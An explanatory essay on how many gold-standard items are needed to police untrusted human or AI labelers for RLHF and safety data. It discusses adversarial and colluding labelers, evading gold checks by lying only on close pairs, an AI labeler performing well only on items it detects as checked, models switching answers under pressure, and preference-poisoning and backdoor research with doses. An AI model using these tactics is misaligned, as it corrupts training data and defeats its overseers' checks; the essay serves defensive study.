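# How many gold-standard items are needed to police untrusted human or AI labelers?

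## What are gold-standard items, and whom do they check?

A gold-standard item, or gold item, is a question whose correct answer the asker already knows. The asker mixes gold items in with ordinary questions to test whoever is answering. The practice developed in crowdsourcing, where a client splits a big job into small tasks and pays many strangers online to do them. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of that field, lists gold items among the common ways to estimate the accuracy of the finished work and how far to trust each worker.

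AI companies now work the same way. They buy many judgements of their models' writing from strangers and from other AI systems. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review. A "labeler" is any person or AI system that supplies such judgements, and the "requester" is whoever commissions the judgements and must decide whether to believe them.

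### From a label to a model

A preference label is a judgement that one of two answers is better. The labeler sees a prompt and two model-written answers, and clicks one. The record used for training contains the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

From there the process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks into four steps. First, labelers rank outputs. Second, where several labelers ranked the same outputs, the requester merges their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the requester uses the results to build a reward model, which can score any response. Fourth, the requester uses those scores to train the language model.

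The third step is where a click turns into arithmetic. In the standard design, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, the reward model gives responses A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), and the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Training shifts the scores so that the recorded choices become more probable. Suppose A is better and the reward model already scores it one point higher, so the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. If a labeler picks A, training widens the gap by an amount proportional to 0.27, the probability the formula gave B, whereas if the labeler picks B, training narrows the gap by an amount proportional to 0.73. So when the reward model already ranks this pair correctly, a wrong label changes the scores nearly three times as much as a right one.

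The company then has its language model respond to new prompts, scores the responses with the reward model, and trains the language model to produce responses that score well. Nobody compares these responses by hand, so the model can pick up habits the labelers share. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this as one part of current training, alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Some newer methods skip the reward model but still use the labelers' choices, training the language model on them directly.

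A safety label is a judgement of whether a prompt or response breaks a written safety policy. It is usually used directly to train a classifier, a model that sorts new text into safe and harmful. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), labelers saw only the raw prompt, without its earlier label or the other labelers' answers. Each labeler chose among "completely safe", "uncertain safe", "uncertain harmful" and "completely harmful". The researchers then merged the four grades into two for training, so "uncertain harmful" counted the same as "completely harmful".

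AI systems already do some of the labeling. *GLiGuard* (2026) took human safe/unsafe labels as given and used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the unsafe cases into 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies (ways of wording a prompt to get around a model's safeguards). Prompts that people had marked safe were automatically labeled "benign". If a person mistook a jailbreak for an innocent question, the prompt therefore got two wrong labels, "safe" and "benign", and GPT-4.1 never checked it for a jailbreak strategy. In the Aegis 2.0 safety dataset, people label whole dialogues and a jury of several language models labels the individual responses, according to *Enforcing LLM Safety through DMD-based Classification of Prompt-Response Embedding Dynamics* (2026).

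### Gold items, trusted labels and audits

In a gold comparison, the prompt might be "A recipe for four people takes 300 grams of flour. How much do I need for six?" Response A is "450 grams." Response B is friendly, neatly laid out and three paragraphs long, but its answer is 500 grams. The requester's written instructions put correctness above style, so the gold answer is A. The labeler sees the same screen as for any other comparison and gets no hint that this one is a test.

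The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists favoring longer answers and favoring fluent but wrong ones among the common errors in preference data. The flour item tests for both. If the requester had made the correct response the longer one, a labeler who always prefers the longer response would have passed.

The right answer to a gold item is a trusted label, made by the requester or by an expert the requester has vetted. The gold pool is all the distinct gold items a requester owns. Gold density is the share of a labeler's items that are gold, so a labeler who answers 500 items, 25 of them gold, works at a density of 5%. An item's exposure is the number of times it is shown across all labelers. Exposure matters because people notice repeats. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites earlier research in which labelers flagged the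 repeated questions of a small pool.

The same work mentions an alternative, which is to have experts check selected answers after the labelers have given them. If the requester picks those answers at random, this is a post-hoc audit. One gold item can test every labeler who sees it, perhaps hundreds, but it can leak. Audits avoid leaks because not even the requester knows which items the experts will check until after the labelers have answered, but each audited item tests only the few labelers who answered it.

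Careful, well-meaning labelers also sometimes disagree with the gold answer, and how often they do is called the honest error rate. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of carelessness or bad faith. Another way to check labelers, which requires no trusted labels, is to measure how often they agree with one another. Coyne treats gold and agreement as the two main options for validation and observes that gold tests whether labelers conform to the designers' own view. That presumes the designers have a right answer, but for preferences a true label often does not exist, according to *Users as Annotators* (2025).

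### Five kinds of bad labeler

Labelers fail in different ways, and a test that detects one kind of failure may miss another. The kinds below are patterns of behavior, and one person can show several of them in an afternoon.

**Careless** labelers do not read the items. For *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026), a study of opinion on Reddit, the researchers hired only labelers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace who had completed at least 1,000 tasks and had a 98% approval rating. Agreement in the first two batches still fell well short of what the researchers expected. They then found that several of the most prolific labelers were answering at random or by a fixed rule. The approval ratings had not screened these labelers out because many people who post tasks on the platform avoid rejecting bad work for fear of bad reviews.

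A labeler who clicks at random is easy to catch because they get about half of all two-answer gold items wrong. One who always gives the same answer can be harder to catch. If nine out of ten gold items are safe, a labeler who marks everything "safe" will score 90%, so a pool for safety labels needs plenty of harmful items. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, studied an AI-safety dataset whose makers had marked 19 of 123 labelers as spammers. Most of the 19 had answer patterns like other labelers', but those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. An AI labeler can be careless in the same way if it comes to favor one verdict, or whichever response comes first, regardless of the text.

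**Unskilled** labelers read the item, try, and get it wrong. Easy gold items don't detect them, because a labeler who can't judge two answers about drug interactions would still get the flour question right. The gold items therefore have to be as hard as the ordinary work. AI labelers belong to this group whenever the material is beyond their knowledge.

Both failings appear in a 2025 *Inc.* magazine report on Scale AI, a company that supplies labeled data to AI developers. The report, which Landymore summarizes in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, drew on internal documents and former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors flooded "Bulba Experts", a Scale program for training Google's AI, with what the documents called spam: gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". The work often called for advanced degrees that,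 according to a former contributor, many contractors did not have. Some of those caught came back through a VPN, which disguises a user's location. A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" to remove spam before anything reached customers. Even if the spokesperson is right about the safeguards, contributors could have submitted a great deal of spam, and the published accounts do not settle whether any of it reached Google.

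**Strategic** labelers can do the work, but do it properly only where they think someone may be checking. Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, gave 1,000 paid respondents a 34-question survey with two simple check questions in it. 432 people failed at least one check. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 answered everything else flawlessly, so 41% of those who passed got something wrong. Expert reviewers classed over a fifth of that 41% as "smart deceivers", who kept to the required format but supplied junk, such as "one, two, three" where the survey asked for keywords. Some took special care not to fail the checks. The reviewers also found "gold standard preys", honest respondents who gave valid answers but failed a check through inattention. The checks clearly misjudged people in both directions, though two attention checks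 in a survey are very weak gold, and the 41% is not a guide to preference labeling.

Labelers who secretly use a chatbot to do their work belong here too, and whether gold items can catch them depends on how good the chatbot is. For *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one shared what they said was their own termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete the work and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Contractors who review other contractors' work have instructions never to reveal what made them suspicious, because that would help people avoid detection. Gold items also depend on secrecy.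 An AI labeler could itself become strategic if its training rewarded good answers only on checked items and it could tell those items from the rest.

**Adversarial** labelers give wrong answers on purpose, to change what the model learns. Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies and wanted to sabotage them. The contractor sometimes clicked at random with "zero attention to the results" and sometimes deliberately picked the worst output, but doubted that either made much difference among hundreds of other raters. This is one anonymous account, so it shows that the motive exists but not how common it is. A requester would quickly notice this kind of sabotage, because someone who chose at random half the time and picked the worse response the other half would get about 25% of two-way gold items right, compared with 50% for guessing. A more patient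 adversary would label honestly on every topic except one, and gold items on other topics would not detect the false labels. An AI labeler could be adversarial because someone secretly trained it to favor a product or a political view, or because it has picked up aims of its own.

**Colluding** labelers coordinate their answers or share what they know of the tests. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a survey, describes colluding adversaries as particularly hard to handle, because many methods for combining labels assume that labelers make mistakes independently. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) simulated the simplest version by drawing one label at random for each item and having every colluder give it, right or wrong. Such a group looks unusually consistent in agreement statistics. AI labelers can produce the same pattern without coordinating,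 because copies of one model make the same mistakes. A label that a thousand copies agree on is therefore little more reliable than a label from one.

### One thousand labelers, and three ways to count

For example, suppose a requester hires 1,000 labelers who each supply 500 labels, for 500,000 in total, and every ordinary item gets labels from three different labelers. At a gold density of 5%, chosen only for illustration, each labeler answers 25 gold items and 475 ordinary ones, and the ordinary labels cover about 158,000 items. If 100 of the labelers collude and the requester assigns work at random, they will cast at least two of the three votes on roughly 2.8% of those items, or some 4,400.

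"How many gold items does the requester need?" can mean three things. One is the number per labeler, which is 25 in this case. That number limits how sure the requester can be about any one labeler, regardless of how many labelers there are.

Another quantity is the number of distinct items in the gold pool. The 1,000 labelers will give 25,000 gold answers in total. A pool of 25 items would be enough, but every labeler would see every item, so one person who posted the list in a group chat would spoil the test for everyone. With 500 items in the pool, each item would be shown to an average of 50 labelers.

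The last is the number of trusted labels the requester pays experts for across the whole dataset. A pool of 500 gold items needs 500 trusted labels, or 1,500 if three experts must agree on each answer, and every audited item adds at least one more. Reusing gold items keeps this number low however many tests each labeler takes, but each reuse adds to their exposure.

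## Can a preference or a safety judgement have a correct answer?

A gold item only works if its answer is right. The answer to the flour question is easy to check because anyone can do the sum. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a much harder case, taken from a public dataset of preference labels. A user had asked for a refried-beans recipe in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky". One response contained the line "In the mumbling pot where the sizzle-hiss plays" and the other "In a kitchen-bramble, where the skillets sing". Labelers disagreed about which response was better, and no fact about the recipe or the poem will settle the disagreement.

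### How often careful people agree

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked professionals to compare pieces of work from their own occupations. The experts took over an hour per comparison on average, and two experts judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a preference as half an agreement. For *SocialArena* (2026), three labelers each chose among four options. All three gave the same answer on only 39% of items, though guessing would have produced 6%.

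Older projects got similar numbers. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time when comparing summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the contractors who labeled the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

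Some published datasets report much higher agreement, partly because their creators filtered out disagreement. They usually report weighted kappa, which is 0 when labelers agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.89 in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). They collected at least three labels for each pair of responses, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. In the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after a similar selection and other quality steps. Selection like this can produce agreement even from random labels, because if five people choose between two options by tossing coins, at least three will always match. Zhang and colleagues analyzed the unfiltered labels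 and found that, leaving aside pairs on which nobody felt strongly, labelers disagreed about which response was better on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of pairs in another dataset, MultiPref.

A little algebra turns an agreement rate into a rough honest error rate. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and each careful labeler independently finds it with probability p. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

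p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement rate of 0.73, the figure for OpenAI's researchers, gives p ≈ 0.84. A labeler as accurate as those researchers would miss about 16% of gold items if the gold answers were perfect, but 27% if each gold answer were a single researcher's opinion, because the answer key would contain errors too.

The agreement rate also depends on the item. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, 80% on the easiest, and 95% where they had discussed the pair. Some of the disagreement probably came from oversights that discussion could fix, although people also persuade each other when they discuss a pair.

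A missed gold item is therefore limited evidence that a labeler is careless. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 labelers click at random, the other 900 are careful, and everyone answers 25 two-way gold items. If the careful labelers miss 27% of the items, they produce about 6,100 misses and the guessers 1,250, so any single miss has an 83% chance of coming from a careful labeler. If the careful labelers miss only 5%, they produce about 1,100 misses, and a miss is slightly more likely to come from a guesser. A requester can still separate the two groups by counting each labeler's misses over enough items, but the number of items needed grows quickly with the careful labelers' error rate.

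It also makes pass marks hard to set. When OpenAI selected labelers for InstructGPT, it used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with its researchers' answers. The researchers on the summary project agreed with each other 73% of the time, so on average they would have narrowly missed that cutoff if tested against one another's answers, though their task was different. A separate group of labelers, whom OpenAI hired without screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group.

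### What a written policy changes

How much people disagree depends a lot on what the requester asks them. In *MKA* (2026), human raters marked professional work against pass/fail criteria, and pairs of raters agreed 99.8% of the time, compared with about 58% expected by chance. *MKA* took its agreement measure from GDPval, whose experts reached 71%. The two studies used different tasks and raters, but they also asked different kinds of question. "Does this report include a cash-flow forecast?" leaves much less to taste than "Which of these reports is better?"

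A written policy can do the same for safety labels. In an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), three groups labeled the same 200 Twitter posts for hate speech. People who gave their personal view agreed 73.9% of the time, but chance alone would have given about 67%, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.20. A group with detailed written guidelines reached 0.78. A third group, told to apply criteria but given only a short definition, got 0.15, so the improvement came from the detail in the guidelines and not from the instruction to be objective.

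In another pair from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks how to design a video game about overthrowing the US government. One response refuses and the other joins in enthusiastically, and labelers disagreed about the pair. If a policy permits fiction unless it contains usable real-world instructions, the requester can defend one answer by citing that rule. A labeler who thinks the policy is foolish can still apply it correctly. To test the labeler, the gold answer only has to be correct under the policy, even if the policy itself is wrong.

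When crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared two responses, they agreed 66.5% of the time on which was safer and 69.0% of the time on which was more helpful. One likely reason for the disagreement on safety is that a list of forbidden things does not rank two responses that both break it, or two that both comply. When a single judgement had to cover both helpfulness and safety, agreement fell to 61.7%.

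### When one person gives two answers

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons they had made three days earlier, without seeing their old choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, a small sample. In a two-way choice, someone who repeats their own answers 68% of the time can match a fixed set of gold answers at most 80% of the time, however well the requester chose those answers.

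Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels have no preference behind them. They propose four tests of whether a labeler's answer stays the same after a delay, a rewording or a change in presentation order, and whether it is consistent with the same person's answers to related items. They had the data to try the delay and rewording tests. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, one person rated the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. One gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version. When two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time, though only three pairs of prompts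 qualified.

The researchers also sorted 44 cases in which someone had given identical PRISM responses scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 of these, like the "Hello" case, offered nothing to have a real opinion about. In another 14, the person seemed to be switching between reasonable criteria. For example, one person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Neither type makes a good gold item, because an honest labeler could get it wrong.

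Then they tested what happens if a requester drops the inconsistent labelers. In PluriHarms, this flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of labelers also rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the shift that filtering causes, but dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average only about half that far. Either way, a requester who filtered labelers to clean the data would also make the harm ratings stricter.

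The filter measures consistency without using repeated items. It divides the spread of a labeler's ratings within one theme of harm by the spread in random batches of that labeler's ratings. A labeler who carefully separates mild from severe prompts within a theme will have a wide spread and look inconsistent, so the filter may remove some of the most discerning labelers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the workers with poorer agreement did not help.

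### Whose answer is the gold answer?

Whether a requester should use gold at all depends on the labelers' role, and Coyne distinguishes three views of that role. On the *extension* view, labelers apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. The designers' gold answers are right by definition, and the designers may overrule labelers who disagree. On the *evidence* view, labelers know something the designers don't, either a fact, such as a medication dose, or what a community finds offensive. On the *authority* view, labelers are a "mini-legislature", a representative sample of the public whose choices count because of who made them.

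Coyne advises against using either gold items or agreement statistics to check labelers who stand in for the public's preferences or exercise authority over the model, because a divided public has no reason to agree. Agreement is a sensible check on factual judgements. Gold items arguably are too, if their answers come from a calculation or a reference work rather than the designers' taste.

Projects have answered this question differently. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, so screening labelers for agreement with themselves was at least consistent with that goal. Anthropic's 2022 team let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not filter them on agreement. If the workers' own definitions are the standard, their 63% agreement with the researchers was not a defect, although the team called it poor.

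Gold items cause a problem when a requester wants to learn what the public prefers but screens labelers with gold answers based on its own preferences. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch self-defeat. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 labelers like short answers, and the requester has marked the longer response as correct on 10 of the 25 gold items only because it likes thoroughness. Those 100 people miss all 10 and, at a 5% error rate, about one of the others. They score 57%, barely above the 50% expected from random clicking, so a 75% cutoff removes them along with the random clickers. The reward model's training data then excludes the tenth of labelers who prefer short answers.

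Labelers disagree about length often enough to make this a realistic worry. When Zhang and colleagues examined why labelers had split, length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, compared with 14% and 24% for errors in the responses. Removing gold items would not be enough to protect the minority, because majority voting would still discard its labels later. Zhang and colleagues also found that standard reward models favored one response about as strongly on pairs that divided labelers as on pairs that didn't.

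This objection seems to me decisive against using gold items on matters of taste when the requester claims to be finding out what people want.

This objection is weak when applied to the flour question. The natural reply is therefore to limit gold items to those on which almost all experts agree, and to choose experts from different employers, since colleagues may agree only because they share an employer's outlook.

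Keeping only the items on which all experts agree reduces errors but requires more labels. If three experts each have the 16% error rate worked out above, and their errors are independent, all three agree on about 60% of candidate items. Fewer than 1% of the agreed answers are wrong, compared with 16% for a single expert. But the requester discards the other 40% of candidates, so pays for about five expert labels per usable gold item rather than three. A pool of 500 gold items therefore takes roughly 2,500 expert labels.

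### Checks that need no answer key

For everything else, the requester can test whether labelers are consistent with themselves. The simplest check is to show a pair again later. Swapping the two responses the second time catches labelers who choose by position. The requester can also check for logical consistency by comparing three responses to one prompt. A labeler who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C, and choosing C over A makes a cycle. The table gives the results to expect on two-way choices if the requester randomizes the positions of the responses.

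| Labeler's habit | Same choice on a plain repeat | Same choice after a swap | Cycles among three responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Always clicks the left-hand response | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Reports the opposite of an honest judgement | As a careful labeler | As a careful labeler | As a careful labeler |

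Safety ratings can also be checked for logical consistency. One PluriHarms labeler gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version with injuries, which is hard to defend on any view of harm. Rewording a question catches labelers who react to surface phrasing, provided the meaning stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as equivalent, but they reject changing "accurate" to "accurate and complete" because that adds a criterion.

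One recommendation is to repeat 5–8% of each labeler's items, with at least 20 other items in between. For 500 labels, 5% is 25 repeats. Someone guessing would give the same answer again on 12 or 13 of them, and a careful labeler would do so on 17, at the 68% rate found in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Either count often varies by two or three by chance, so plain repeats don't distinguish guessers from careful labelers well when the two responses in a pair are close in quality. Repeats should work better on pairs where the labeler first called one response much better, since those choices were more stable.

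None of these checks detects a labeler who is consistently wrong, such as an unskilled one who repeats the same misconception about drug interactions or an adversarial one who always favors one company's products. The checks don't test whether an answer is right, so they pass saboteurs as well as honest labelers with minority views. The labeler in the table's last row passes every check as easily as an honest person, because reversing a stable, orderly set of preferences produces another one. Only an outside answer, such as a gold item, exposes the reversal.

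Filtering labelers by consistency can even help saboteurs, because a simple dishonest rule is easier to apply consistently than a difficult honest judgement. If 100 of the 1,000 labelers follow such a rule and the requester drops the less consistent half of the workforce, all 100 could remain, doubling their share from 10% to 20%.

### The cost of testing only easy items

The requester therefore still needs gold items, but those with near-unanimous answers are easy enough for unskilled labelers to pass. Experts could discuss close pairs before settling on an answer, or the requester could split a broad comparison into narrower questions with clear answers. Both options cost more, and neither helps when the two responses are equally good, such as two equally competent poems.

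The share of easy items may also shrink as models improve, because two strong responses to the same prompt are harder to tell apart. Patwardhan and colleagues found that experts agreed most about the work of less capable models, which was easier to distinguish from a human professional's.

If the gold items are all near-unanimous, an adversary can pass them by answering obvious items honestly and lying only on close ones. If 39% of ordinary pairs divide labelers, as in MultiPref, each labeler in the running example sees about 185 such pairs among 475 ordinary items. One hundred adversaries could then give about 18,500 false answers that look like honest disagreement.

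## How many bad labels does it take to damage a model?

Those 18,500 false answers would be 3.7% of all the labels the requester bought. Experiments on corrupted feedback differ widely in how much damage bad labels did. In one, a reward model lost only 4.5 points of accuracy after researchers reversed 30% of its labels. In another, reversing 0.5% did obvious damage. The lowest figure cited is 0.3%, which in the running example would be 1,500 labels, the full output of three labelers. Much of the difference depends on whether the errors are random or someone chooses which labels to corrupt.

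### Errors that fall at random

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed the labels on a random share of the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's public preference data and trained reward models on the result. The models were small, one with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 2 billion. On 8,552 test pairs with their original labels, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the training labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, it fell by 17.4 points, to the level of guessing.

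Wu also measured the reward margin, which is how much higher the model scores the chosen response than the rejected one. The margin shrank much faster than accuracy. Reversing 16.3% of the labels halved the margin for the smaller model, and reversing 32.6% halved it for the larger one.

A little algebra shows why the two measures come apart. Suppose labelers prefer response A with probability p, and a fraction f of all labels then gets reversed at random. The data will show A winning with probability

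(1 − f)p + f(1 − p) = ½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½).

If the fraction of reversed labels, f, is below one half, the better response still wins more often than it loses. With enough data, the reward model therefore ranks the two correctly, but with a smaller gap between their scores. If response A's true score is one point higher than B's, A should win 73% of the time. With 10% of labels reversed, A wins 68% of the time and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78 points. The gap halves when about 23.5% of labels are reversed, which is between Wu's two figures.

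A narrower gap matters when the reward model is used to choose between responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, had the corrupted reward models pick the best, and scored the picks with the uncorrupted model. The picks got worse as corruption rose, and at 50% they were no better than random. Yet the scores the corrupted models gave their own picks kept rising with the number of responses to choose from, so a requester watching those scores would have seen steady progress. Wu did not train a language model with the corrupted rewards, which might have done more damage.

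The reward models also favored longer responses more strongly, which is the bias the flour question tests for. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed.

Wu estimates that 10–15% of the labels were already wrong before the reversals. That may be too low, since Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which implies an error rate of about 25% if both groups were equally accurate.

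Careless labelers may do fairly little damage. A labeler who clicks at random is right half the time, so 200 of the 1,000 labelers would have to guess to reverse 10% of the labels. If Wu's result carries over, a requester who never noticed the guessing would lose about one point of accuracy. Some training methods tolerate such errors better than the standard one.

### Close pairs and clear pairs

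In a further test, Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time selecting them by margin. Reversing the pairs with the widest margins left most of the signal intact, while reversing those with the narrowest margins nearly destroyed it. After the narrow-margin reversals, the smaller reward model disagreed with its uncorrupted counterpart about which response was better on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after the wide-margin reversals. Reversing half of all labels at random produced 44% disagreement.

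This is surprising, because mislabeling two nearly equal responses should be a small mistake. Wu's explanation is that the reward model learns disproportionately from close pairs. The training formula supports this for correct labels, which barely change the scores on clear pairs. But wrong labels change the scores most on clear pairs, so the formula alone doesn't predict the result. The experiment is worth repeating on other data before anyone relies on the result.

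If this result holds, adversaries who lie only on close pairs also do the most harm per lie. But Wu tested close pairs only at a 30% rate of bad labels, which is far higher than the rate these adversaries produce.

### Would the labelers notice?

Labelers may miss wrong labels even when asked to look over their own work. Wu tested something close to this with 50 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each person compared 20 pairs of responses and was sometimes asked on the next page to explain their choice. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four.

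One participant picked a response explaining that the name "morning star" for Lucifer comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The swaps show that labelers are bad at recognizing their own labels. They don't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swaps came after people had chosen. If a software bug or a saboteur reversed the stored answers, asking labelers to confirm them would catch few of the changes. Their written reasons were more useful. In 34.5% of the swaps, the reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen, so a reviewer who compared it with the stored label could have noticed the mismatch. In another 21%, the reason fitted the swapped response, and most of the rest were too vague to tell.

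Wu then ran a similar test on fifteen AI models with 200 pairs. When calmly told that they had chosen the other response, nine models accepted this claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time. Several were apparently just checking the text of their earlier answer. When that answer contained no reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, and three other models also accepted the claim significantly more often.

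Pressure changed the models' choices much more often than deception did. Wu told the models truthfully what they had chosen, said the other response was much better, and suggested they reconsider. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may switch less often. But a requester who asks AI labelers leading follow-up questions could reverse a large share of the labels, even with no adversary involved.

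### Errors that somebody aims

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared random and deliberate label corruption in *SAFER*. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on roughly 102,000 pairs, mostly about safety, and scored them on a public benchmark. Reversing a random 0.5% of the labels, about 510 pairs, changed the safety scores by less than a point. Reversing 510 pairs chosen for their relevance to safety cut the smaller model's score from 92.3 to 83.1 and the larger one's from 94.9 to 86.9. With 5% reversed, the scores fell to 71.8 and 75.1. Scores for ordinary chat held up throughout, so a check of general quality would not have revealed the damage.

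Selecting the pairs required access to a reward model already trained on the same data. When GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, selected the pairs instead, reversing 5% left the smaller reward model's safety score at 91.9. Human labelers, who see one comparison at a time, are even less able to judge which ones matter.

Shi and colleagues cite *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) as showing that an attacker can manipulate a model by reversing 0.3% of the labels.

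Experiments from 2023 and 2024 measured the damage in the finished language model, and their shares of bad labels are mostly larger. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) trained a language model directly on the choices in 42,537 pairs. Their best-known figure is also 0.5%, but it applies to an attacker who can alter the prompts as well as the labels and knows which pairs to pick. Such an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes the model misbehave whenever it appears. With randomly selected pairs, planting a backdoor required altering 4–5% of the data. An attacker who could only reverse labels had to reverse about 25% of them, even with carefully selected pairs, to match the effect of reversing a random 50%.

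The reward model also seems to be easier to damage than the language model trained with it. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Rando and Tramèr studied labelers who write their own prompts, which lets them plant a backdoor triggered by a hidden phrase. Corrupting 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the phrase from 73% to about 43%. The language model did not reliably misbehave until about 5% of the pairs were corrupted, or 3% when the attack covered a single topic. Selecting the pairs carefully made little difference to the reward model, unlike in Shi and colleagues' experiment. *RLHFPoison* (2023) likewise reports that an attack on the reward model weakened somewhat in later training, and *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) still describes the effect of preference data on the final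 model as hard to predict.

Attackers who also write the responses have more power. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticize a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, by adding their own pairs to two public datasets, enlarging one by 1% and the other by nearly 5%. In 18 of 24 attempts, the model came to express the chosen opinion in at least 10% of its responses, their threshold for success. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary pairs did not fall. A requester who lets labelers write or edit responses gives them some of this power.

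The table applies these doses to the running example, assuming that the percentages carry over and that each labeler involved gives only false labels.

| Experiment | What the attacker or accident changes | Dose | Effect | Labelers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Labels, at random | 10% | Reward model loses 0.9 points of accuracy | 100 |
| Wu | Labels, at random | 16–33% | Reward margin halves | 163–326 |
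| Shi and colleagues | Labels on selected pairs | 0.5% | Reward model loses 8–9 points on safety | 5 |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Labels on selected pairs | 25% | Language model as harmful as with a random 50% | 250 |
| Rando and Tramèr | Labels and prompts | 5% | Language model has a working backdoor | 50 |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Labels and responses | 1–5% | Language model voices the attacker's opinion | 10–50 |

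### Count or percentage?

The last column would change if the damage depended on the number of bad labels rather than their share. Rando and Tramèr's 5% was about 2,100 pairs. In the running example, 5% is 25,000 labels, which is the work of 50 labelers, but four or five labelers could produce 2,100. If the number is what matters, a requester also can't weaken an attack by buying more honest labels.

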